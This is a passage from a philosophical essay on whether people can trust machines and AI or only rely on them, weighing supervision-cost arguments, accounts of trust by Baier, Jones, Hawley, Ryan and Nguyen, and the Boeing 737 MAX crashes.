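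Ferrario accepts that his account will never persuade some scholars, who think trust involves feelings, obligations or virtues. He also admits that nobody has yet systematically tested the mathematical model against evidence. He defends his account on the practical ground that researchers can measure how much users rely on a system and how much effort they put into checking it, whereas they have been unable to agree on what trust is. This is a good reason to study reliance, but a sceptic could study the same things without calling any of them trust.

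### What an hour of supervision is worth

In an example with invented figures, supervising an automated system costs $50 an hour. The supervisor catches 80% of the system's failures, and each one she misses costs $10 million.

If the system fails once in 100,000 hours on average, unsupervised failures cost $100 an hour. Supervision saves $80 of this and is worth paying for. If the system fails once in a million hours, failures cost only $10 an hour, and supervision saves $8. An operator who knows these figures will supervise only the first system. She should stop supervising once failures are rarer than one in 160,000 hours.

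Does she trust the second system, or has she merely done the sum?

Taddeo would see no conflict between the two. In her model, a rational agent trusts when the likely advantage is high and the risk is low, because trusting is then the most convenient choice. The operator's calculation also depends on a judgement about the system, since she would have kept watching if she had thought it failed once a week. She can't have checked that judgement herself, because a million hours is about 114 years. She must have taken the failure rate from the manufacturer or from the records of many similar systems. Even if she only calculates about the machine, she probably trusts whoever gave her the number.

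However, her behaviour depends on things unrelated to the system. If new cameras cut the cost of supervision to $5 an hour, she'll start watching again, although neither the system nor her opinion of it has changed. On Loi and colleagues' first rule, her trust has fallen because cameras have become cheaper. They do say that comparisons of trust make sense only in the same context, which includes the price of monitoring. That rules out comparing her trust before and after the change, but it doesn't explain why a change in price should have anything to do with trust.

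She might also stop watching because watching achieves too little. If a supervisor could catch only 10% of the first system's failures, supervision would save $10 an hour, and she would leave that system alone too, even though it fails ten times as often as the second. Loi and colleagues describe a similar case with an employee who forgets or ignores every correction. His manager lets him do simple jobs in his own way because he is not trustworthy enough to be worth supervising. They conclude that reasons not to monitor someone are not always reasons to think well of him.

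The philosopher Arnon Keren argues that reasons for trust are pre-emptive, meaning they set aside the reasons for checking rather than just outweigh them. A man who trusts his wife doesn't compare a private detective's fee with the value of the information. The operator did make that kind of comparison about checking her system, and she'll make it again when the price changes. By Keren's standard she is calculating rather than trusting, and many people would agree.

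A defender of step 3 can reply that this standard is too strict for machines, and even for much ordinary trust between people. A shopkeeper who stops counting a regular customer's coins has probably noticed that counting isn't worth the time. But if leaving something unwatched to save money counts as trust, then people's trust in autopilots shows mainly that autopilots rarely fail and that watching them is expensive. It would not carry over to an AI agent unless the agent's failures were also rare or did little harm.

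### Four hard cases

Ferrario and colleagues distinguish *simple trust*, a willingness to rely on a trustee without "control", from *reflective trust*, which is a belief. They use "control" to mean gathering more information about how reliable the trustee is. A person with both has *paradigmatic trust*, which they suggest is what most people mean by "trust". The table uses their categories, with likely examples.

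| | Relies without checking | Does not rely without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the system is trustworthy | Paradigmatic trust: a passenger who thinks flying is safe | Deviant reflective trust: a pilot who thinks the autopilot is reliable but must monitor it |
| Does not believe it | Deviant simple trust: a careless operator who has no opinion of the system | No trust: a user with no alternative who checks whatever she can |

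A captain may be certain that the autopilot will level off at 24,000 feet and still watch the altimeter, because that is her duty. If supervision rules out trust, she can't trust the autopilot, however good it is. The table also puts her in an odd place, alongside Ferrario and colleagues' example of deviant reflective trust. In that example, two co-workers whose countries have been at war can't overcome their suspicion, although each has good reason to think the other trustworthy. The captain monitors the autopilot because a rule requires it, not because she is suspicious.

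Ferrario has a reply, because Bob's hospital also requires a series of checks, however well he knows the system. Ferrario says Bob's trust can still grow as he becomes more confident in the system, even if the amount of checking stays fixed. This follows from the second of Loi and colleagues' rules. Two captains who make the same checks can therefore trust the autopilot to different degrees.

The reply works, but it changes step 3. An observer in the cockpit would see both captains supervise the autopilot in the same way, so he could not tell which of them trusted it more. He would have to ask what each believed, or what each would do if the airline dropped the rule.

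Suppose two passengers are sitting behind a locked cockpit door. One is reading, while the other would watch the pilots for the whole flight if they let her. Neither supervises the pilots, so step 3 gives the same result for both.

In a footnote to *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi discuss a similar case, in which a physician has read an AI system's test results and justifiably believes that it is trustworthy. But he can't choose whether to supervise it, and he wishes he could. They say he lacks fully warranted trust, because his belief is not why he leaves the system alone. By the same reasoning, the anxious passenger doesn't trust the flight, though the one with the book may.

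It is unclear what the calm passenger trusts. Ferrario and Loi argue that a patient whose doctor uses AI should ask whether the doctor and the system are reliable together. The pair does better if the doctor notices some of the system's mistakes, so the public can trust AI only if it trusts the people using AI not to rely on it completely. If the same is true of airliners, the passenger trusts a crew with an autopilot, and she is right to do so partly because the pilots keep checking it. Her calm is then poor evidence that people trust unsupervised machines.

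Taddeo describes two bank customers who have their bills paid automatically. One has read reviews, met an employee and seen that the bank has paid every bill so far. The other, whom she calls gullible, picked a bank at random because he didn't want to think about his bills. According to Taddeo, both trust the bank and differ only in how they assessed it and what they wanted from the arrangement.

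That seems right for the gullible customer, since people can trust foolishly, as anyone who falls for a confidence trick does. A theory of trust doesn't have to explain when trust is sensible, and Ferrario can add that careless reliance fails his third test because it isn't based on what the system can do.

But the formula gives a strange result for a lazy operator. In the illustration above, suppose that each hour of operation is worth $1,000 and that protection grows evenly with spending up to $50. With q at 2, an operator who carefully watches the less reliable system has a trust level of about 0.95. A colleague who plays games on his phone has a level of 1, or full trust, because the integral is zero when monitoring is zero. He would have the same level even if he thought worse of the system than the first operator does, provided that he still expected a net gain.

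Loi and colleagues could answer that the lazy operator doesn't care whether the system works, so he lacks the goal that reliance requires and the formula doesn't apply to him. This answer covers complete indifference but not the more common carelessness of someone who would be very upset by a failure yet has never thought about whether one might happen. Ferrario and colleagues would call this simple trust and point out that people say small children trust their mothers, although a small child has no theory of her mother's reliability. The comparison may not hold for an adult at a control desk.

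People can delegate a task without supervising the system that does it or trusting it. For example, a woman may be able to apply for a state benefit only through an automated system that she thinks is bad and can't inspect. She uses it because she would otherwise get nothing, so it would be unreasonable to say that she trusts it.

The applicant's case is the easiest for Taddeo to explain. She doesn't consider the system trustworthy, so she fails a condition of the definition, even though step 3 leaves that condition out. Loi and colleagues also want to call her trust low. They discuss a person who relies on someone else for lack of options, can hardly monitor him and has seen signs that he is unreliable, and they attribute that person's low trust to low expectations. They also exclude any benefit that comes from the act of relying itself, such as escaping a punishment for refusing.

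The formula from Loi and colleagues gives the low trust they intend if the passenger monitors a little, because even a small amount of checking has a large effect when the stakes are close to zero. It does not if she monitors nothing. Suppose she presses the emergency landing button after her pilot collapses, believing that it has one chance in ten of working. If she counts only what she stands to lose by pressing it, the stakes are positive but close to zero, since she would have died anyway. With no monitoring, the formula then assigns her full trust even though she expects to die. If she counts her death as the loss, the stakes are probably negative and the formula gives no value for her trust.

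The best repair is to put the reason into step 3, as Ferrario and Loi do with their physician. A person would then trust a system when she leaves it unwatched *because* she judges it reliable enough. This excludes the benefit applicant, the anxious passenger and the bored operator. It also makes steps 1 and 2 insufficient, since a record of what people delegate and how seldom they check doesn't show why they don't check. An IT manager who tested a supplier's updates for a year, found no faults and stopped testing would count as trusting the updates, but the phone owner who has never thought about them would not.

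## The view that people rely on machines and trust only the people behind them

Under the repaired version of step 3, an IT manager who has stopped testing a supplier's updates still trusts the software. Many philosophers would say that the manager only relies on the updates, and that any trust is in the supplier. On their view, it doesn't matter how long the testing went on or why it stopped, because software is the wrong kind of thing to trust.

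If they are right, step 3 is false, and step 4, that people already trust machines, loses its support. Passengers would still trust many people, including pilots, mechanics, engineers and inspectors. But they could learn little from that about whether to trust an AI agent, which comes from different people at a different company.

### What an autopilot lacks

In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) considers shoppers after someone has deliberately poisoned food at their local shop. They may have to keep buying there. They can rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits, but they have lost confidence in other people's good will. Baier concludes that to trust someone is to depend on that person's good will, whereas reliance can rest on habit, fear or anything else that makes a person predictable.

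Baier also distinguishes betrayal from disappointment. If Kant had slept in one day, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

An autopilot fails Baier's condition because it has no will, good or bad. It would hold its height just as steadily for a hijacker. It also lacks the discretion that Baier thinks usually comes with trust. She models trusting on entrusting, in which one person leaves something she values in another's care and lets him judge, within limits, how to look after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple, for example, exceeds those limits even if she means well. A first officer can use this discretion to question a captain who asks for the wrong height, but an autopilot would simply fly to that height.

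Pilots, on the other hand, are on Baier's list of people to whom others hand over their bodily safety with hardly any sense of recklessness. She also allows for unconscious trust, so the passenger with the book may trust the pilots without ever having thought about them. Carr's requirement of a conscious decision would rule this out.

Relying on someone's good will is not enough for trust, as Holton's example of a confidence trickster shows. The trickster relies on his victim's good will, since an unkind person would keep her money, but he doesn't trust her. For Holton, trusting someone means relying on her from the "participant stance", the attitude people take to those they regard as responsible for what they do. In trust, this attitude includes a readiness to feel betrayed.

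Alberto Giubilini, in a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, retells Holton's example of a climber who can pull herself up by a rope or by a companion's hand. She may think them equally reliable and still have a further reason to take the hand. She will feel let down if her companion makes no effort to lift her, but she would not feel let down by the rope. Giubilini adds that she could calculate whether the rope will hold, and perhaps whether her companion is strong enough, but not whether he will be willing to try.

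On this view, people rely on an autopilot as they rely on a rope, without trusting it. A captain can swear at the autopilot, but it isn't responsible for what it does, so she can't reasonably ask it for an explanation or an apology.

Karen Jones at first kept Baier's requirement of good will and added a second condition, that the trusted person will be moved favourably by the thought that someone is counting on her. Jones later dropped good will as too vague, because it leaves out much ordinary trust if it means friendly feeling and explains very little if it covers every decent motive. She then held that a trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to do what that person expects.

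*From Trust to Trustworthiness* explains why people would need the word "trust" as well as "reliance" and "reliability." A town can build embankments against a river, but the river can't anticipate what the town will do next. A dog can anticipate, and it behaves differently when another dog signals that it is about to attack. A person can also take into account that somebody else's plans depend on her, and others can plan on her doing so and ask for her help on that basis. "Reliance" and "reliability" already cover rivers and dogs, so "trust" is left to describe this way of dealing with dependence, which is available only to creatures who can think about each other's plans.

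An autopilot does not meet this condition because people's dependence on it gives it no reason to do anything. It holds altitude the same way with 180 people on board as on a delivery flight with empty seats. Engineers could program it to turn more gently when a passenger count shows that the cabin is full, but it would then be responding to a number, and the concern for the passengers would be the engineers'. Jones did allow for trust in artificial agents, however. In a 1996 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she wrote that people can rely on machinery but "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted".

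Katherine Hawley (2014) explained trust in terms of commitments rather than motives. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch to work because she misjudges quantities, and someone else eats the leftovers. If one day there are none, he goes hungry but has no grounds for complaint, because she never undertook to feed him. If the two regularly ate together and she had told him what she was planning to bring, he could expect an apology.

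Hawley's other example is a shelf that collapses under a vase. The shelf had no commitment to hold the vase, so it would be inappropriate for the owner to feel betrayed.

An autopilot has no commitments either. Its specification can look like one, but the manufacturer made the commitment to meet it. On Hawley's account, commitments can be implicit, can come with a job and need not be made to the person who trusts. A parent can trust her daughter's friend to take the daughter home from a party, even if the friend promised only the daughter. By the same reasoning, a passenger can trust an engine manufacturer to keep promises it made only to the airline.

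### Ryan's argument that nobody can trust AI

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) uses ideas like these to argue against a proposal by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan divides theories of trust into three kinds. On the *rational* account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what one wants, whatever their motive. The *affective* account, held by Baier and by Jones in her early work, adds that they act out of good will. On the *normative* account, trusting someone means expecting them to do what they ought to do, and one may blame them if they don't.

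Ryan's argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Accounts of trust are rational, affective or normative.
2. AI fails the affective account, because it has no feelings and another person's trust can't move it.
3. AI fails the normative account, because it can't be responsible for what it does.
4. AI can meet every condition of the rational account.
5. The rational account describes reliance and not trust.
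6. Therefore people can rely on AI but can't trust it.

Few people would dispute premise 4. The rational account requires only that the user has confidence in the system, believes it is competent and is vulnerable to what it does, and many users meet all these conditions.

Premise 2 is equally hard to dispute for autopilots. Ryan argues that engineers can make a system imitate emotional reactions, but that its decisions still don't matter to it. He limits the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative. An AI agent that both writes code and books flights is not narrow in that sense. It may have no more feeling than an autopilot, but that would need a separate argument.

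Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, argues more cautiously that public bodies can't defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" as an accurate description. She points out that scientists and philosophers do not agree that AI has the intentions or moral capacities that trust between people requires, and that nobody has published a rigorous forecast of when it will. Her argument doesn't depend on knowing what AI systems are like inside, and it holds up better as the technology changes.

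Ryan supports premise 3 with a story from Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, so he orders Johnny to drive through a red light. Johnny refuses, because its job is to protect the people in the car, and resists when he tries to take over. Tavani would feel let down, but he thinks it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betraying him, since its programming left it unable to do anything else. That reasoning may also rule out accusing a human chauffeur of betrayal, if his choices have causes that he didn't choose. The premise is more plausible if it rests on the simpler point that there is nobody in the robot to blame.

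Ryan's argument depends mostly on premise 5, which treats the rational account, the only account of trust that AI satisfies, as an account of reliance. His main example, taken from the philosopher Nancy Nyquist Potter, is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The rational account implies that they can trust him, but Ryan thinks this is absurd, even though they can rely on him.

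But the example also counts against some normative accounts. Ryan lists Margaret Urban Walker among the defenders of the normative account, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people can be trustworthy from many motives, including fear of penalties, as long as they act as they should. On her version, the staff could still trust the employer. So the example supports theories like Baier's, in which motive matters, against both of the others.

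Ryan makes a stronger case with the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is but may reasonably differ over whether to trust her. Former enemies sign peace treaties even though each has a terrible record with the other. This would not count as trust in Taddeo's model, which requires a record of success above a threshold. It seems that people sometimes trust others more than the record supports, and that a theory of trust as prediction leaves this out.

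But a theory that doesn't cover every kind of trust can still describe one kind. The philosopher Paul Faulkner distinguishes *predictive trust*, which is relying on someone and believing she will do what you rely on her to do, from *affective trust*, which includes the expectation that she ought to do it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that both kinds are genuine but only affective trust can end in betrayal. Deroy cites a similar distinction between "relation-based" and "performance-based" trust, from work on robots by Law and Scheutz. People have performance-based trust in a robot when they count on it to be capable and reliable without human supervision.

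That is almost the same as step 3. A defender of the step could say that she meant performance-based trust, and that she and Ryan disagree only about a word. She could then keep step 4, but performance-based trust can't support step 6. That step bases its division of responsibility on cases where one person delegates to another who can answer for what she did, whereas performance-based trust gives a user no one to blame and no claim to an explanation.

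Even between people, trust doesn't always carry the possibility of betrayal. Some parents lend a teenager the family car believing he may well abuse their trust, but hoping that being trusted will make him more responsible in time. If he brings the car back with a dent in the door, they will probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed, because they half expected it. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and most treat it as unusual.

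Cases like this raise a difficulty for premise 1, because no single account seems to fit all the trust there is between people:

- Good will is missing when a patient trusts a surgeon simply for her professionalism.
- The participant stance is present, but trust may not be, when a man comes to rely on his partner to cook every night although she has made it clear that she doesn't want this to be a matter of trust.
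- Responsiveness requires the trusted person to know that someone is counting on her, yet people are often unaware of who trusts them.
- Commitment fails in a case from the philosopher Andrew Kirton. A sailor struggling in the water trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, because the officers were relatively safe on lifeboats. The rescuers did their duty, and he felt betrayed.

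Some philosophers have concluded that there are several forms of trust. If they are right, a machine that fails one account might still satisfy another, and Ryan's list of three accounts may be too short. His own definition also seems to leave room for a weak form of trust in AI. He lists confidence, competence, vulnerability, possible betrayal and the right motive as components of trust, says that they come in degrees, and requires trust to have "many" of them. By his count, AI has three of the five. To rule out weak trust in AI, he has to say that trust always requires possible betrayal and the right motive, which his opponents deny.

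Still, the objection gives less support to the idea that people can trust machines than it might seem to. Every case listed above involves a person who could have chosen to do otherwise, and an autopilot fits none of the four accounts. Someone who thinks that trust has many forms still has to describe one that a machine can fit. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* offers one, in which trusting something means no longer asking whether it will work.

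Step 6, the conclusion of Ryan's argument, is ambiguous. Ryan claims that AI lacks the capacity to be trusted, which suggests that nobody can trust it. But he also says that any trust people place in it is *misplaced*, and misplaced trust is still trust. A driver who thinks of her car as a loyal friend may be ready to feel betrayed when it won't start. Holton's account is about the stance of the person who trusts, so she seems to meet it, even if her trust is foolish. Giubilini thinks that people trust their cars and pets precisely to the extent that they treat them as human, and observes that nobody talks about trusting the bus. If misplaced trust counts, the conclusion that people already trust machines would be true of some people. But their trust in their cars would be a mistake, so it would give no reason to trust AI agents too.

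### Trusting the makers instead

Anyone who denies that people trust machines has to explain why passengers, patients and phone owners often talk as though they do. Fossa (2019), in *«I Don’t trust you, you faker!» On Trust, reliance, and artificial agency*, starts from the delegation of tasks to artificial agents. He thinks "reliance" describes people's relation to these agents more accurately than "trust". But other people design, make, sell and deploy the agents, and a user who relies on an agent may trust those people through it. Fossa describes this as the agent mediating trust. Similarly, a patient who takes a pill relies on the pill and trusts the people who made and prescribed it.

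According to Nguyen's summary, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg thinks people can have more than a practical relationship with a designed object, because they are willing to hold its designers to account when it fails. On this view, the betrayal someone feels when her iPhone dies is really directed at the company, so her anger makes sense even if she does not imagine that the phone has a mind. A passenger who blames the autopilot for a rough landing may likewise be complaining about the airline or the manufacturer.

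In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, explains why complaints about a machine should go to the people behind it. Al builds on Jones's idea that by trusting someone, we tell them "I'm counting on you". This gives a trustworthy friend an extra reason to keep a secret. But trusting a car doesn't stop it from breaking down, and YouTube's algorithm won't recommend better videos to a viewer because she trusts it. Al argues that the function of trust is to make people less vulnerable to those they depend on, and that it can't do this with AI. Blame may also lead developers to do better next time, but it has no effect on how Google Maps plans a route.

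His claim is less secure for chatbots, because their answers vary with what the user types. A user who adds that her job depends on the answer may well get a different one. Al could reply that her words changed the output as any other words might have, and that the system didn't treat her dependence as a reason. That may be right, but it is a claim about what happens inside the system. He could no longer settle the matter just by observing that a machine behaves the same when told that someone is counting on it.

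Al also thinks that people can trust animals and institutions, as long as these respond to trust. He says that a hospital whose staff didn't care about their patients' trust would not be trustworthy even if it delivered perfect care. This standard is demanding, since some patients would be satisfied with perfect care from indifferent staff.

Institutions matter here because a passenger rarely knows any of the people behind her flight. Ryan discusses Walker's example of a passenger who receives bad service on a plane. It would be foolish to tell her that she may resent individual employees but not the airline. Buechner and Tavani (2011) use the example to argue that trust can spread over a network that includes artificial agents. Ryan thinks it shows the opposite, because a passenger who trusts the airline as a whole need not trust each member of its staff, and there is even less reason to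 think that she trusts each of its machines.

It isn't obvious, though, that she can trust an airline. Jones thought in 1996 that people can trust organizations, since she was willing to say that firms and government bodies have wills. According to Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023), Hawley doubted this, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to groups. If Hawley was right, someone who stops trusting the autopilot and trusts its manufacturer instead has only exchanged one kind of reliance for another. They could try to trust particular people at the company, but they probably can't name any.

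Nguyen objects on different grounds, arguing that trust in an object doesn't always go with trust in its maker. Climbers deciding whether to trust an old rope may think very well of the company that made it, but what matters is how much use and abuse the rope has had, not the company's intentions. He also observes that people who build machine-learning systems often don't understand how the systems work inside. When they don't, confidence in the builders gives little reason for confidence in the systems.

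A defender of Ryan's view can accept that the rope shows there are two questions. She would say that a climber who doubts the rope is doubting its reliability, and that calling this a lack of trust in the rope already assumes Nguyen's account. She can also say that the people behind the rope include its manufacturer, whoever stored it, whoever lent it, and anyone who inspected it. For an airliner, they include the mechanic who changed a part the day before.

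### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Software played a large part in both, so they are a hard test for the view that only people can betray anyone.

The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal surface at the tail and pushed the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch.

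MCAS was not part of the autopilot. It worked only when the autopilot was off and a pilot was flying by hand.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. Pilots who already flew the previous 737 could qualify on the MAX with a short computer course and no time in a simulator. Boeing reasoned that an MCAS fault would look like one pilots already knew, in which the tail surface moves without a command, and that they would deal with it in the same way.

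Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty sensor that mechanics had fitted the day before. Its readings were about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered the automatic nose-down commands more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, who countered them less strongly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The previous evening, another crew had faced the same problem in the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that moves the tail surface.

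After the crash, Boeing reminded airlines of that procedure, and a few days later it told them about MCAS by name. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also cut the power to the motor. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail surface by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

In their final report on Flight 610 (2019), Indonesia's accident investigators named nine contributing factors. These included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, the design's dependence on a single sensor, and missing information in the manual. But they also included a repair shop's miscalibration of the sensor and gaps in the previous crew's account of what had gone wrong.

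The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure focused mainly on Boeing and the FAA in its final report on the aircraft (2020). It found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. Official guidance was based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also criticised the FAA for weak oversight. The agency delegates much of the work of certifying aircraft to the manufacturer's employees, and the committee found that some of those at Boeing had failed to pass on safety concerns. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA allowed it to keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

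In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know that Boeing had extended the software to low speeds, such as those just after take-off.

The claim that a machine betrayed the crews is strongest from the point of view of a pilot who had flown 737s for years. On earlier models, pulling back on the control column stopped the tail surface from pushing the nose down, but on the MAX it did not stop MCAS from doing so. When the nose kept dropping, such a pilot would have found that the aircraft no longer did something he had long since stopped thinking about, and "betrayed" is a natural word for that.

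But the software worked as Boeing had designed it to. It was responding to a false reading. The Lion Air pilots had not delegated anything to it, and they can't have decided to leave it unsupervised, because nobody had told them it existed. They depended instead on their manual being complete, which was up to people at Boeing and the FAA.

Hawley's account fits this well, because a manufacturer that writes a manual for pilots is committed to telling them about anything that can repeatedly push the nose down. Jones's fits too, since the people who wrote the manual knew that pilots would count on it. Baier's can also apply, even though nobody at Boeing wished the crews any harm, because she describes trust as accepting that another person might show ill will or a lack of good will, while not expecting it. A company can betray people in her sense by caring more about the cost of training than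 about what they need to know.

The repair shop seems to have made a mistake, and some of Boeing's engineers may have honestly believed that pilots would react within four seconds. Jones argues that feeling betrayed is the wrong response to someone who fails by accident. On that view, the passengers' families could reasonably feel betrayed by those who hid what they knew, but not by those who were wrong.

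Identifying those people is harder. Boeing admitted to deception as a company, but in 2022 a jury acquitted the only employee whom prosecutors had charged. If Hawley was right to doubt that people can trust groups, the families may have been betrayed without being able to point to anyone who betrayed them. Blaming the software instead would not help them, but the case shows that the advice to trust the people behind the machine can be hard to follow.

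The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots must train for it in a simulator. A passenger boarding one today may think that few aircraft have been inspected more thoroughly and still not trust Boeing, which would put her in the opposite position to Nguyen's climber.

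## Trust as no longer asking whether the thing will work

A beginner halfway up a climbing wall may know that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use but still be unable to stop worrying about hers. An experienced climber using the same rope thinks only about the next hold. Both rely on the rope, since either could die if it failed, but according to Nguyen only the experienced climber fully trusts it.

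To trust something, in his sense, is to rely on it while putting the question of its reliability out of mind. He does not mean that she thinks the rope has good will, or that she is really trusting the people who made it. He allows for other forms of trust that only people can receive. If he is right, people can trust autopilots without mistaking them for persons, and step 4, that people already trust machines, could be true.

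### The unquestioning attitude

Nguyen defines trusting a thing to do something as having an attitude of not questioning that it will. This attitude has two layers, a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will work and a disposition to brush aside doubts about this. He borrows the structure from Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person intends to do something and also intends not to let anything deflect her. Nguyen thinks people need such habits because they can't think about everything at once and have to treat some matters as settled.

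This kind of trust comes in degrees, because dispositions can be strong or weak. It can also survive an interruption. Someone who trusts a friend's knowledge of films may doubt one claim about an old cast list and go on accepting the rest. People can also have this trust despite general doubts. A psychologist who studies how memory fails still trusts her own memory if she acts without hesitation on what she remembers about breakfast. By the same reasoning, an engineer who writes papers about autopilot failures could trust the autopilot on her flight home.

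Nguyen's example of reliance without trust is a muddy field full of gopher holes. A walker examines the ground before each step and is still wary when she puts her weight down. When she trusts the ground, as on a pavement, she thinks about other things, and one uneven slab won't change that. She neither trusts nor distrusts an ordinary hiking path. She may walk along it for some time without thinking about her feet, but the first bump will make her look down.

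Good evidence may not be enough to produce trust. Arno Ilgner, who trains climbers, has beginners fall onto the rope repeatedly until they are bored. They already have reason to think it will hold, and the practice helps them stop thinking about it. Nguyen lost his own trust in other drivers after one swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on. He thought no worse of the average driver afterwards and relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer put them out of his mind.

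Evidence isn't necessary for trust either. A toddler who eats whatever his father hands him trusts his father without ever having considered whether he is reliable. Here Nguyen disagrees with the repaired version of step 3. Under that version, the phone owner doesn't trust her overnight updates because she has never judged them reliable, but on Nguyen's account she can still trust them.

### Why a calendar can seem to betray its user

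Baier treated the possibility of betrayal as a sign of trust, and Nguyen agrees, so he has to explain how anyone could feel betrayed by an object. He starts with people's complaints about themselves. A person may feel betrayed by her shaking hands or failing memory, although neither ever promised her anything. She feels this way because they were part of how she acts and have stopped working as parts of her should.

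Nguyen thinks that people take outside objects into their agency in much the same way. He trusts the online calendar on his phone, which means he goes to the appointments it lists and assumes he is free when it shows nothing. He uses its entries as he uses his own memories. If it lost an appointment, part of his own planning would have failed. He calls the reaction to such failures alienation, and describes it as a type of betrayal "or at least close neighbor".

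This gives him an answer to Hawley's collapsing shelf. He agrees that the collapse would only annoy him, because he never made the shelf part of what he does. He would react much more sharply if his car's steering failed or his computer mouse moved erratically. He also uses the test against Hawley. His university's payroll staff are supposed to meet his needs, and he would be furious if they didn't, but he wouldn't feel betrayed because they are so distant from him.

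Intuitions differ even about the broken alarm clock. A Prindle Institute article (2024) accepts that someone who misses a flight because the alarm didn't go off may well feel betrayed by the clock. It explains the feeling using Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude, without assuming that the clock had any good will.

Nguyen answers the objection that talk of trusting objects is metaphorical with examples from outside philosophy. They include an earthquake survivor who wrote of being betrayed by the ground and a trail-running book that tells runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles. The running book is the better evidence because runners often have to rely on a bridge anyway. So the advice must be to slow down and pay attention, which is what Nguyen means by withholding trust.

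The earthquake example shows less, because a person can be deeply shaken without having been wronged. Similarly, a user whose calendar fails may feel something close to betrayal and still have nobody to blame. Nguyen himself says he isn't trying to show that objects deserve moral criticism, so his account doesn't support step 6, which applies to AI the division of responsibility found in existing delegation.

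### In the cockpit and at the desk

A pilot who scans her instruments to see whether the autopilot is levelling off at 24,000 feet is still asking whether it will work, so in Nguyen's sense she relies on it without trusting it. She probably does trust the altimeter, because she accepts its reading and judges the autopilot by it. If she checks the altimeter against her colleague's, she is trusting her eyesight instead. Nobody can check everything at once, so even careful supervision depends on leaving something unquestioned.

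An office worker sees nothing in her calendar until eleven, so she starts a long piece of work. She trusts the calendar, and it doesn't occur to her that her phone may have failed to fetch a new entry.

The supervision account gives the same answers here, since the pilot supervises and the office worker doesn't. The two accounts differ on people whose thoughts don't match their behaviour. By the test in step 3, the anxious passenger trusts the airline as much as the passenger with the book does. Nguyen would say she doesn't trust it because, like the beginner on the wall, she can't stop asking whether she is safe. A user who stops checking her calendar but keeps worrying about it is in the same position.

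In the opposite case, a pilot looks at the instruments on schedule but no longer takes in what they show. She appears to be supervising the autopilot, but in Nguyen's sense she trusts it, and she would be slow to notice a fault.

It is less clear whether, on Nguyen's view, a captain trusts the autopilot if she is certain that it will work and checks it only because the rules require her to. The philosopher Gordon has described cases in which one person seems to trust another while checking on him, and the captain's case may be similar. If she really asks at each check whether the autopilot is working, she doesn't trust it. She does trust it if the checks are a formality, but that also makes her a worse supervisor. Many captains are probably somewhere in between, which a theory that allows for degrees of trust can accept.

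Nguyen's neutral state also describes an operator who stops supervising a system because supervision costs too much, and starts again when cameras become cheaper. She reconsiders whether to check the system whenever the costs change, so she isn't disposed to resist that question. Like the walker on the hiking path, she neither trusts nor distrusts the system.

On this account step 4 is true of many people, but that gives no reason to trust anything else. People can stop thinking about a bad system as easily as a good one. Nguyen himself warns against a new kind of gullibility, in which people build each new technology into their lives without considering what they are letting in. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list online, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it. Each of them can therefore direct what the other does, but so can Google, which stores the list and could add or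 delete items. Companies can also change a product after its users have stopped thinking about it. Someone who came to trust a search engine five years ago may never have considered whether to trust the present version, and she no longer makes the checks that might have shown her the difference.

### Whether it is safe to call this trust

Even if Nguyen has described a real attitude, "trust" may be a bad name for it. One comparison from conceptual engineering lists four tasks for a concept of trust: distinguishing trust from reliance, explaining how people come to cooperate, making sense of reactions like betrayal, and allowing for distrust. If everybody used the same concept and knew which one it was, neither Nguyen's concept nor one reserved for persons would have a clear advantage. The concept reserved for persons would let people say who would respond to being counted on, while Nguyen's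 would let them say what they had stopped checking.

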